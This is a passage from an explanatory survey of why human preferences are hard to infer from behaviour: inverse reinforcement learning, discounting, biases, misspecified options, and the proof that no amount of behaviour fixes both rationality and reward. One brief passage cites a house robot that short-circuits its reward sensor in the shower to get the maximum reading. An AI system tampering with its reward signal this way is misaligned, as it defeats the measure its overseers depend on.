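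The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then calculates, for each environment, how much the expert's policy would shift with each possible change in the weights. It takes the next demonstration from the environment where the policy would shift most with the changes that the data have so far left uncertain.

Villin and colleagues measure error by how much value the expert would lose if someone acted on the inferred reward, in the available environment where that loss is largest. They prove that after the first phase this loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, there may be a further loss that more demonstrations cannot remove, because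 none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave the learner 100 demonstrations and ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, then tested the results in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, all pairs of environments differed to a similar degree, while the "mixed" sets contained both similar and very different pairs.

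| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments helped most in the mixed sets, where cycling through the environments uses many demonstrations on ones that give nearly the same information. With a single environment, inferring a reward did worse than copying the actions, because too much of the reward was left undetermined for it to transfer well.

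In a second experiment with sets of 100 random mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the reachable squares are all equally good. Active choice from the start did best in these tests, but the proof doesn't cover it. Villin and colleagues suspect that the cycling phase their theory requires is longer than necessary. They have tested the method only on small, fully enumerated environments.

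### Fixing one reward in advance

Economists often have records from only one environment, so they add an assumption instead. They assume they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state, usually doing nothing or leaving, and often set it to zero. As Rawat and Rust explain, this supplies the one number per state that behaviour does not determine, so all the other rewards can be worked out.

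In the two rooms, the natural anchor is "stay". Setting its reward to 0 in both rooms gives v(A) = 12.41 and v(B) = 3.41, so the rewards for "move" are 9 in A and −9 in B. This anchor is wrong because staying in B is really worth 1, and it produces the shaped reward of 0, 9, 0 and −9 again. That reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly, so the data don't reveal the error. But for the swapped version, it predicts that the expert will almost always choose "move" in A, when they actually choose it 29% of the time.

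*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) replaces the anchor action with a more flexible requirement, a known average reward in each state. This helps when people rarely take the anchor action, which leaves the older method with few observations. In medicine, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply the average.

Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction. Its anchor is the choice to stop reading, which is assumed to give a reward of zero and no rewards afterwards. This assumption is reasonable if stopping is worth about the same to a reader after every chapter. If readers tend to stop at bedtime, their wish to sleep may appear in the model as a dislike of the next chapter.

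### Decisions under uncertainty

People sometimes face gambles in ordinary life like the ones Amin and Singh's experimenter sets up. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without being certain of the facts, such as whether to quarantine a traveller who may be infected. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision reveals something about how the official weighs public health against personal freedom. It would reveal nothing about this if a perfect test had cleared the traveller, because nobody would then choose quarantine.

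Their running example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the chance of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

q(1 − c) ≥ (1 − q)c, which simplifies to q ≥ c.

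The doctor's threshold therefore equals c. A doctor who treats patients when the chance of a heart attack is at least 20% regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Each decision by this optimal doctor still gives only an inequality, but decisions about patients with many different risks narrow the range of possible values of c from both sides. Laidlaw and Russell prove that log(2/δ)/(pε) decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, 738 are enough, and if there are no cases near the threshold, no number of decisions is enough.

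The method also works for some doctors who decide badly. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best use of both. An observer who knows this can calculate each patient's risk from the same two measurements and recover c exactly. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, recovering c requires observing many more decisions and making a further technical assumption. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal on average, even unlimited data may not identify c.

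Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected cost. If a doctor starts treating patients at a true risk of 10% but mistakes that risk for 20%, the observer would infer that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor actually considers it four times as bad.

### What is possible with people

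A psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, but nobody can redraw a city to find out what one driver wants, or give that driver a different discount factor. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing how the same expert adapts to changes that happen anyway, such as those in financial markets. Such changes may be too small or too rare, as with Denmark's car tax. Researchers could also compare two people who differ in patience, but only if both want the same things.

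Even a single person's preferences have to stay the same across environments. Someone who switches from driving to the train when a road closes may reveal how they weigh time against comfort, but not if they also had a child that year. The two-room equations allow a partial check because there are four of them and only three unknowns apart from the constant. If the reward for being in B doubled between the two observations, no single reward would fit both sets of choices, and the observer would know that something had changed.

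The check can also fail. If the expert doesn't notice the swap and keeps choosing "move" in A 71% of the time, the equations have a solution, in which v(A) = v(B). The observer would then infer the log-probability reward, plus a constant, and wrongly conclude that the expert has no preference for B.

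## Choosing a model of the expert's noise and biases

Even with unlimited data from well-chosen environments, an observer can misjudge an expert who didn't notice the swap, because the behaviour model assumes the expert knows what the actions do. Two analysts who assume different behaviour models can attribute opposite preferences to the same person.

### What a 73% choice reveals

The softmax formula is the most common behaviour model. For a single choice between two options worth r₁ and r₂, with no later consequences, the log-odds of choosing the first are β(r₁ − r₂).

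Suppose someone takes tea instead of coffee 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so β(r₁ − r₂) ≈ 1. The choices determine only this product. Tea may be worth 1 more than coffee to this person if β = 1, 10 more if they are careless (β = 0.1), or 0.1 more if they are careful (β = 10). Watching for another year would make the 73% more precise but would not separate β from r₁ − r₂.

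If β is the same for all of a person's choices, it cancels out when an analyst compares the strength of two preferences, such as a liking for tea and a dislike of queues. But some people choose drinks less carefully than they choose queues. An analyst who assumes a single β will underestimate how much these people care about tea compared with queues.

The formula also doesn't specify why the person sometimes takes coffee. Researchers in machine learning often treat the 27% as mistakes, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) do in *Human irrationality*. Economists usually assume the person has reasons the observer can't see, as in Rust's model of Zurcher. Under that assumption, the person really does prefer coffee on 27% of days, perhaps after a bad night.

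Both accounts predict the same choices but have different implications for anyone who wants to help. Let β = 1, and let tea be worth 1 and coffee 0. If choosing coffee is a mistake, the person gets 0.73 a day on average, and a canteen that served only tea would raise this to 1. If their tastes vary from day to day, free choice is worth log(1 + e) = 1.31 a day, by Rawat and Rust's expression for the average value of the best available option, and the tea-only canteen would lower this to 1.

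Rawat and Rust mention a third account, by Matejka and McKay, in which finding out which option is better takes effort. A sensible person stops looking before they are certain, because avoiding every error would take more effort than it is worth, so they sometimes choose the worse option.

### When a bias looks like a preference

A softmax expert chooses the better option more often than the worse one. If someone usually chooses the worse option, an analyst who assumes softmax behaviour will conclude that it is the better one.

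Impatience can have this effect. Suppose a person values a reward t steps away at its size divided by 1 + t (hyperbolic discounting). They can choose between a reward of 6 at a certain time and a reward of 10 three steps later.

| When the person compares them | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps before the 6 is available | 6/6 = 1 | 10/9 = 1.11 |
| When the 6 is available | 6/1 = 6 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

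Five steps in advance, the person prefers the reward of 10, but on arrival they take the reward of 6. Someone who discounts exponentially, by a factor of γ per step, would never change their mind like this, because moving both rewards five steps further away multiplies both values by γ⁵, so their order stays the same.

Now suppose an analyst sees only the final choice and assumes exponential discounting with γ = 0.95. A person with this discount factor would take the smaller reward only if it were worth at least 0.95³ = 0.857 of the larger one. The analyst therefore concludes that the ratio is at least 0.857, although it is actually 0.6. This conclusion fits the observed choice, but an assistant that relied on it would pick the smaller reward even when planning five steps ahead, where the person wants the larger one.

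An analyst who also saw the earlier preference would find that the two choices conflict. With γ = 0.95, choosing the 10 in advance implies a ratio of at most 0.857, and choosing the 6 on arrival implies a ratio of at least 0.857. Only exact indifference fits both choices, whatever the value of γ. An analyst who assumes softmax choice can avoid the conflict by attributing one of the choices to chance.

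In a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans simulate this kind of error. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Someone who discounts exponentially would do it on the first day or not at all. After six days of delay, a program that assumes optimal choice plus softmax noise assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to Alice than the effort. When she does the work on day nine, the estimate returns roughly to where it started, because the program's model can fit the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. A second program, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

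### Allowing for temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes such errors in its behaviour model. Its simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. They choose by the softmax formula and discount future rewards hyperbolically. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a place can be tempting from nearby without being the best overall.

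Naive walkers expect to stick to their current plan. One of them sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Sophisticated walkers can predict their own changes of mind, so one with similar tastes takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

The program starts with a range of possibilities for the walker's preferences, beliefs, noise, strength of discounting and type, then updates them together from the observed route. It finds that the naive route is explained well either by very noisy choices or by a naive walker who values the café somewhat more than the doughnuts. If the naive walker valued the café less, they would not have set out for it, and if they valued it much more, they would have resisted the doughnuts.

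The walker's beliefs can change the inference just as much. The longer route also leads towards a noodle shop, which is closed. If the walker thought it was open, they may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. If they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of how much they like noodles.

In one test, the walker eats doughnuts on two occasions and takes the long route to the café on a third. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. A version that doesn't model time-inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and attributes the café trip to noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly divided, but even then, far more people chose the café than would have if everyone had simply counted visits.

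People's explanations also depended on what they already knew. One group of 120 had seen earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, who had not seen those trips, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation.

These experiments show that the program interprets behaviour much as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work.

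### What stays hidden when the discounting is known

Knowing exactly how someone discounts does not remove the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits, which come one step after exercising, have a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. The person discounts by 1/(1 + t), so rewards at the three steps are weighted by 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

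Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it is better than going home. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. What the person does depends on how they deal with this conflict:

- A resolute person follows the original plan, so they join and exercise.
- A naive person joins, then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't exercise, so they never join.

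All three people have the same rewards and discount future rewards in the same way. An analyst who assumed optimal choice with exponential discounting would conclude that the naive person enjoys buying memberships and that the sophisticated person doesn't think the gym is worth the effort.

Skalse and Abate prove that even if the analyst knows both the discounting and the type, the softmax behaviour of a naive or sophisticated person determines the reward only up to a form of potential shaping adapted to the person's discounting. In the gym example, if both of a member's options become worse by 30, exercising costs 46 and going home costs 30. If joining also becomes better by 15, it gives 14 instead of costing 1. Someone deciding whether to join counts a loss one step away at half its size, so the two changes cancel. A member's two options have worsened equally, so the choice between them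 doesn't change either.

The two rewards lead to different best choices for a person who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.95. With the original numbers, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 15.2 + 27.1 = 10.9, so this person should join. With the altered numbers, it is worth −2.6, so they shouldn't. We therefore can't learn from watching the hyperbolic discounter whether the gym would be a good choice for them if they were consistently patient.

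Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises in nearly every environment that eventually ends. For softmax versions of all three types, and whatever the true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when γ equals the person's discount for the first step, which would be 0.5 here. They consider only environments that end because the hyperbolic weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so a steady reward that never ended would have infinite value. They leave open which of the three types best describes real people.

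There is also no neutral way to say which policy is best for someone whose preferences conflict over time. If a person wants to exercise before joining a gym but wants to go home after joining, an assistant has to favor one of those preferences over the other.

### When a known bias helps

A softmax expert reveals more about its reward function than an optimal one. Chan and colleagues found that people with systematic biases can also reveal more than optimal experts, provided that the analyst models the bias correctly. They used simulated people because a real person's true reward function can't be observed.

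"Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference" models biases by changing one part of Bellman's equation at a time. For example, replacing the maximum with a softmax adds noise, distorting the transition probabilities can represent optimism, and reducing the discount factor makes a person short-sighted. The experiment used 20 random environments with ten states each. Three states had unknown rewards, with 64 possible combinations, and a program given the exact bias inferred these rewards from up to 30 observed steps. For seven of the eight biases, at their most helpful strength, the program inferred rewards better from biased behavior than from perfectly rational behavior. The exception was a bias in which people undervalue large gains and losses and weigh the two differently.

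Rational people who want different things often do the same thing, so their behavior can reveal little about what they want. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a great deal about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. The program was choosing among four possible rewards. It learned almost nothing from watching the far-sighted driver, but about as much from the short-sighted one as it would have from ruling out two of the four.

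The benefit disappears if the analyst mistakes the bias for noise. When Chan and colleagues modelled every biased person as a softmax expert, the program's estimates were sometimes worse than its prior, which used none of the behaviour. The two-room example shows how this can happen. Both actions in a room earn the same immediate reward, so an expert who considers only the next reward chooses at random in both rooms. An analyst who assumes a softmax expert with γ = 0.9 would conclude that A and B are equally good, though B is worth 1 more per step. An analyst who knew the expert was short-sighted would learn nothing from this behaviour, but wouldn't be misled.

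An approximate model may be enough to avoid the worst errors. In many of the simulations, a program given the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed softmax noise. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, also did less harm than assuming softmax noise. But Chan and colleagues note that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one requires a precise model. Most of their tests used very small environments. Learning the bias from the same behaviour is a further problem.

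### Missing information and different concepts

An analyst can also misjudge a perfectly rational person by being wrong about what that person knows. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. If the analyst assumes that the person knew the opening hours, the analyst may conclude that they like walking. Someone who takes a useless medicine may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Forgetfulness is especially hard to model. A person who keeps resetting forgotten passwords may appear to be doing so on purpose.

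In the two-room example, suppose the expert wrongly believes that the effects of "stay" and "move" are swapped in room A. With β = 1, the expert now chooses "stay" 71% of the time in both rooms, hoping to reach B from A and to remain in B. An analyst who assumes that the expert knows the true dynamics can explain these choices perfectly with a reward of 0 for staying and −0.9 for moving in either room. The analyst would then conclude that the expert dislikes moving, when the expert actually wants to be in B.

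People may also use different concepts from the analyst. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a pedestrian who has no concept of a bike lane and stands in one. An observer who assumes the pedestrian has that concept might think that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

Simulated walkers in mazes provided a similar test case. The walls contained gaps, like unlocked buildings in a city, but some walkers treated every block of wall as solid. One of these walkers preferred a pink goal to a yellow one, but only one of three mazes had a route to pink that avoided the gaps. The walker went to pink in that maze and to yellow in the other two. A program that assumed the walker understood the gaps inferred with confidence that it preferred yellow. Another program allowed for the possibility that the walker didn't understand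 them and correctly inferred a preference for pink, since a walker that preferred yellow would not have gone to pink when it could reach both.

Of 100 people who saw the same routes, 70% also got this right. In the three easier cases, where either the walker understood the gaps or the preferred goal was always reachable, 98% or 99% did. The successful program had an easier task than any analyst of a real city, because it had to consider only one concept that the walker might lack. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a short, hand-written list of possible misunderstandings would not be enough outside the laboratory.

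### Wrong assumptions about the options

Choices reveal preferences only in comparison with the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. If the shopper had only one option in mind, the softmax formula gives that option a probability of 1 whatever their preferences, so the purchase reveals nothing about them. If the analyst assumes that the shopper considered both packs, the purchase suggests that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

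Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind with a robot that learned from routes across grids containing lava. They varied which routes the person could choose and which ones the robot thought were available, then measured how much reward the robot lost by having the wrong list. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, because the robot usually ended up taking an equally good route. The averages differed greatly:

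| How the robot's list was wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Both lists include the best route; the robot's omits some of the person's other routes | 0.04 |
| Both lists include the best route; the robot's adds routes the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Both lists include the best route; the robot's omits some routes and adds others | −0.001 |
| The person lacks the best route; the robot's list adds it and omits nothing | 0.23 |
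| The person lacks the best route; the robot's list adds it and omits some of the person's routes | 2.06 |

A negative loss means that the robot did better with the wrong list than with the right one. The first two errors are the reverse of each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove that the losses from the two errors cancel on average if the errors are equally likely and the person would choose the same route from either list.

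The last error is so harmful because the person may have chosen the worst route on the robot's list. In one case, the person had only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long walks and lava, although the person disliked both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes this extreme error less likely. But a long list can also include options the person never noticed. This happens in the peanut example, where the list omits nothing but wrongly includes a better option.

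### Records that are too short

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would push its accuracy below 99%. Choosing the model that predicts better would then attribute the wrong preference to the person. The error would become obvious if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first model would predict that the person keeps doing the boring task.

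Most available data make long-term goals even harder to infer. Internet services more often have short records of many people than complete records of a few. If some people study and others relax on a given evening, they may have different goals or be at different stages of pursuing the same one. Longer online records still leave out much of a person's life. They may show that a student read course notes every night, but not that the student passed the exam and got an internship.

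Even a complete record of an expert's behaviour might not be enough to identify the expert's preferences. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in a wide range of situations, including ones that nobody has observed. Steinhardt and Evans argue that people reject this theory because of what they know about addiction, and that this knowledge is hard to state as a formal assumption.

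### Learning from several imperfect experts

A researcher who can't describe an expert's mistakes may still be able to say how serious they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the behaviour model with a limit on how far each expert's total reward falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function under which all the experts stay within their limits.

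In the two-room example, suppose that an expert starts in A, waits one step, then moves to B and stays there. Under the true reward, the delay lowers the expert's return by 0.9. A researcher who knows only that the shortfall is at most 0.9 can conclude that B is worth at most 1 more than A per step. A can be worth at most 0.11 more than B, because otherwise leaving A permanently would have lowered the return by more than 0.9. This range includes the true difference, and the researcher can find it without explaining why the expert waited.

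Adding an expert can only narrow the range of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can come close to those that make the best policy optimal, even if no expert is nearly optimal. This requires experts varied enough that every seriously wrong reward conflicts with the limit for at least one of them.

One test of the method used a grid with 20 portals, where each expert knew how to use a different one and ignored the rest. Under the inferred reward, the truly best policy fell short by an average of 0.389 with one expert and 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the experts do often, including walking past portals, which all of them often do.

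A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required up to five software tools. Each expert used only one tool correctly and made errors with the others. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time after training on one expert and 75% of the time after training on all five. With the maximum-entropy method, it did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

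In both experiments, the experts had different gaps in their knowledge, so each could supply something the others lacked. Twenty people who all procrastinate would not correct one another. The method also depends on the limits the researcher sets. In the two-room example, a limit of 0.5 instead of 0.9 would exclude the true reward, because B could then be worth at most 0.56 more than A. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits when the right ones are unknown, then tightening them while checking performance on separate data. That works when someone can measure performance, as with arithmetic. To measure how far Bob falls short, a researcher would first have to decide how much Bob values smoking.

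## Trying to learn the expert's rationality and reward together

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still misses it. An analyst may infer that the student wanted to finish on time or that the student enjoys writing late into the night, depending on the model of behaviour the analyst uses. Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one option is to have a program learn the student's biases from the same data as the preferences.

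Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour is enough to infer both an expert's rationality and their reward without further assumptions. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

### Why every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which takes any reward function and returns the policy the person would follow if they had those rewards. The planner contains the person's skills, habits, biases and mistakes. A rational person's planner returns the best policy for any reward, while a procrastinator's returns one that puts off unpleasant tasks. A decomposition of a policy π is any pair of planner and reward for which p(R) = π.

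An analyst who assumes softmax choice with β = 1 has already chosen the planner and only has to infer the reward. Here the analyst has to infer both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst knows the person's whole policy, so the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of data.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into π. The one-line proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. This planner describes someone who would behave the same way no matter what they wanted. Since it produces π from every reward function, behaviour alone rules out none of them.

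Changing the environment let Amin and Singh's experimenter narrow down an optimal expert's rewards, but it doesn't help when the expert's rationality must be learned too. Shah and colleagues extend the proof to planners that take the environment into account. Their planner returns whatever the person does in each environment, regardless of reward. In the two-room example, the person in room A switches from "move" to "stay" when the actions swap effects. An optimal expert who wanted to be in B would do this, but so would someone who chooses "move" in the original version and "stay" in the swapped one whatever they want. Any new observation can be added to this planner's instructions, so no observation rules out any reward.

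### Three odd explanations of an umbrella

Suppose a man takes an umbrella on a cloudy morning. The sensible explanation is that he wants to stay dry and plans accordingly. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other explanations, which they call degenerate, that fit everything he does equally well.

The man may be indifferent, wanting nothing and taking umbrellas on cloudy mornings only because that is how he acts. He may instead be perfectly greedy, always choosing the action with the highest immediate reward. In that case he wants each thing he does for its own sake, including taking an umbrella on cloudy mornings. Or he may be perfectly perverse, always choosing the action with the lowest immediate reward, in which case he wants to leave the umbrella at home.

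We can also reverse the sensible explanation and suppose that the man wants to get wet, but works against this wish as skilfully as a sensible man would work to stay dry.

Here are the same explanations for an optimal expert in the two rooms, who moves out of A and stays in B.

| Explanation | How the expert chooses | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | best plan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
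| Indifferent | the same way for any reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Perverse | lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sensible, reversed | worst plan | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

These explanations make the same predictions but imply very different actions for a helper. A helper who maximises the perverse or the reversed reward would keep the expert in A forever, at a loss of 9. One who maximises the greedy reward would act correctly in the original rooms, but in the swapped version would choose "move" in A, which now goes nowhere. If the indifferent explanation is right, nothing the helper does matters.

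### Why simplicity doesn't pick the sensible explanation

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Any decomposition contains the policy, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward and write out the result. No decomposition can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate explanations come close to this limit. To build the indifferent one, a programmer takes the shortest program for the policy and adds an instruction to ignore the reward, plus a reward of zero. The greedy one needs a rule that gives 1 to any action that matches the policy and 0 to any other, plus a loop that finds the highest number. The perverse one adds two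 minus signs to the greedy one. If none of these additions takes more than c bits, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c,

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity and the simplest pair is the simplest of all the decompositions that fit. A complete description of how a person acts in every situation might take billions of bits, while c might be a few hundred.

Reversing an explanation, from (p, R) to (−p, −R), also adds almost no complexity. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then plans as p does. Given −R, it flips the signs back and produces the same policy as p does given R. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't distinguish what a person wants most from what they want least.

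Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. The indifferent explanation runs about as fast as the policy, so it still scores well if running time also counts. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but not a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others. In a note to an essay by Armstrong, Rohin Shah writes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to the other complexity penalties used in machine learning, though he takes the proof as a sign that they would fail too.

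### What is proved and what is argued

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and support this with informal arguments. By "sensible" they mean in agreement with human judgements about who is being rational. They have no formal definition of the term, and note that one would probably solve the whole problem.

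One argument is that the sensible explanation has to contain a lot of detail. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's biases would have to specify the size of this effect in every case and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice in a puzzle is rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

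These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complex, but they don't show that it is more complex than the degenerate ones. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might use beliefs and wishes, much as the shortest description of the planets' movements uses the law of gravity. The degenerate explanations would then have to contain the sensible one, which would make them slightly longer.

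A similar argument could be made against using Occam's razor in physics. A physicist could explain the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a law that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that the razor is useless there. However, physicists can make good predictions without knowing whether they have divided laws from starting conditions correctly. A helper has to separate the person's reward from their planner correctly, because it keeps the reward and discards the planner.

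Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its reversal would be nearly as short. Under the usual prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a reversal that took ten more bits would be about a thousandth as likely. Whether the reversal takes more bits at all depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. They restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, where the few operations they use need only short programs, and say that defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem. A language with built-in commands for hope, fear and forgetfulness might make the sensible explanation short, but its designer would already have decided how human minds work.

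### How much a helper could lose

The possible losses are large. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on them from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines with unreliable reward signals. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If the sensor can be wrong in any way at all, the robot can't tell whether the reading is too high for showering or for baking cakes. An irrational person's behaviour resembles such a sensor because it is a distorted sign of what they want.

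The regret of a policy π under a reward R is the value of the best policy minus the value of π. The bound is

max Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ max Regret(π′, R′),

where the left side takes the worst reward R for the helper's policy π, and the right side takes the worst combination of any policy π′ and any reward R′. Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

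To prove this, take the reward R for which the best and worst policies differ most in value, and call those values M and m. The person's behaviour is consistent with both R and −R. Suppose the helper's policy is worth x under R. If the person's reward is R, the helper loses M − x. If it is −R, the best policy is worth −m and the helper's is worth −x, so the helper loses x − m. The two losses add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2.

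In the two rooms, suppose a helper doesn't know whether the expert likes B or dislikes it just as strongly. For someone who likes B and starts in A, the best plan is worth 9, the worst is worth 0, and moving at every step is worth 4.74. A helper that moves at every step therefore loses 4.26 if the expert likes B and 4.74 if the expert dislikes it. No policy can bring both losses below 4.5.

The bound describes the worst case and gives no probability for it. A helper with good reason to think the expert likes B can do much better on average, but that reason has to come from something other than the expert's behaviour.

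### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann call such reasons normative assumptions. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. In the language of probability, the chance of seeing a policy if the person has reward R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum is over all planners. The formula gives no answer until someone supplies P(p), a prior over planners. The assumption that people rarely act against their own wishes would make the perverse planner very improbable, for example, but would do nothing about the indifferent one.

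Looking inside someone's head can provide evidence that behaviour doesn't, but even this requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds two kings, with a third king and two tens among the shared cards. Only an opponent with the other two tens can beat her. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have concluded that Bob is unlikely to hold both tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that he has them. Both explanations fit her call, but her reward in one is the exact negative of her reward in the other.

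Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of the player. One program estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner, so reading the program reveals what she wants. This only works if variables such as "cards" and "estimate" represent what their names suggest, but nobody has labelled the parts of a brain in this way. The essay *Learning human preferences* points out that an observer could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" in a diagram of someone's mind without changing its structure. It suggests adding facts about what the labels mean, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

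Knowing a machine's entire program can still leave its preferences in doubt. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong imagines a machine that presses one of two buttons and changes to the other whenever an outsider presses a switch. Under the same program, the switch could be forcing the machine to act against a lasting wish to press the first button, freeing it to press the second button as it had wanted to all along, or changing which button it enjoys pressing.

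### How people manage to judge one another

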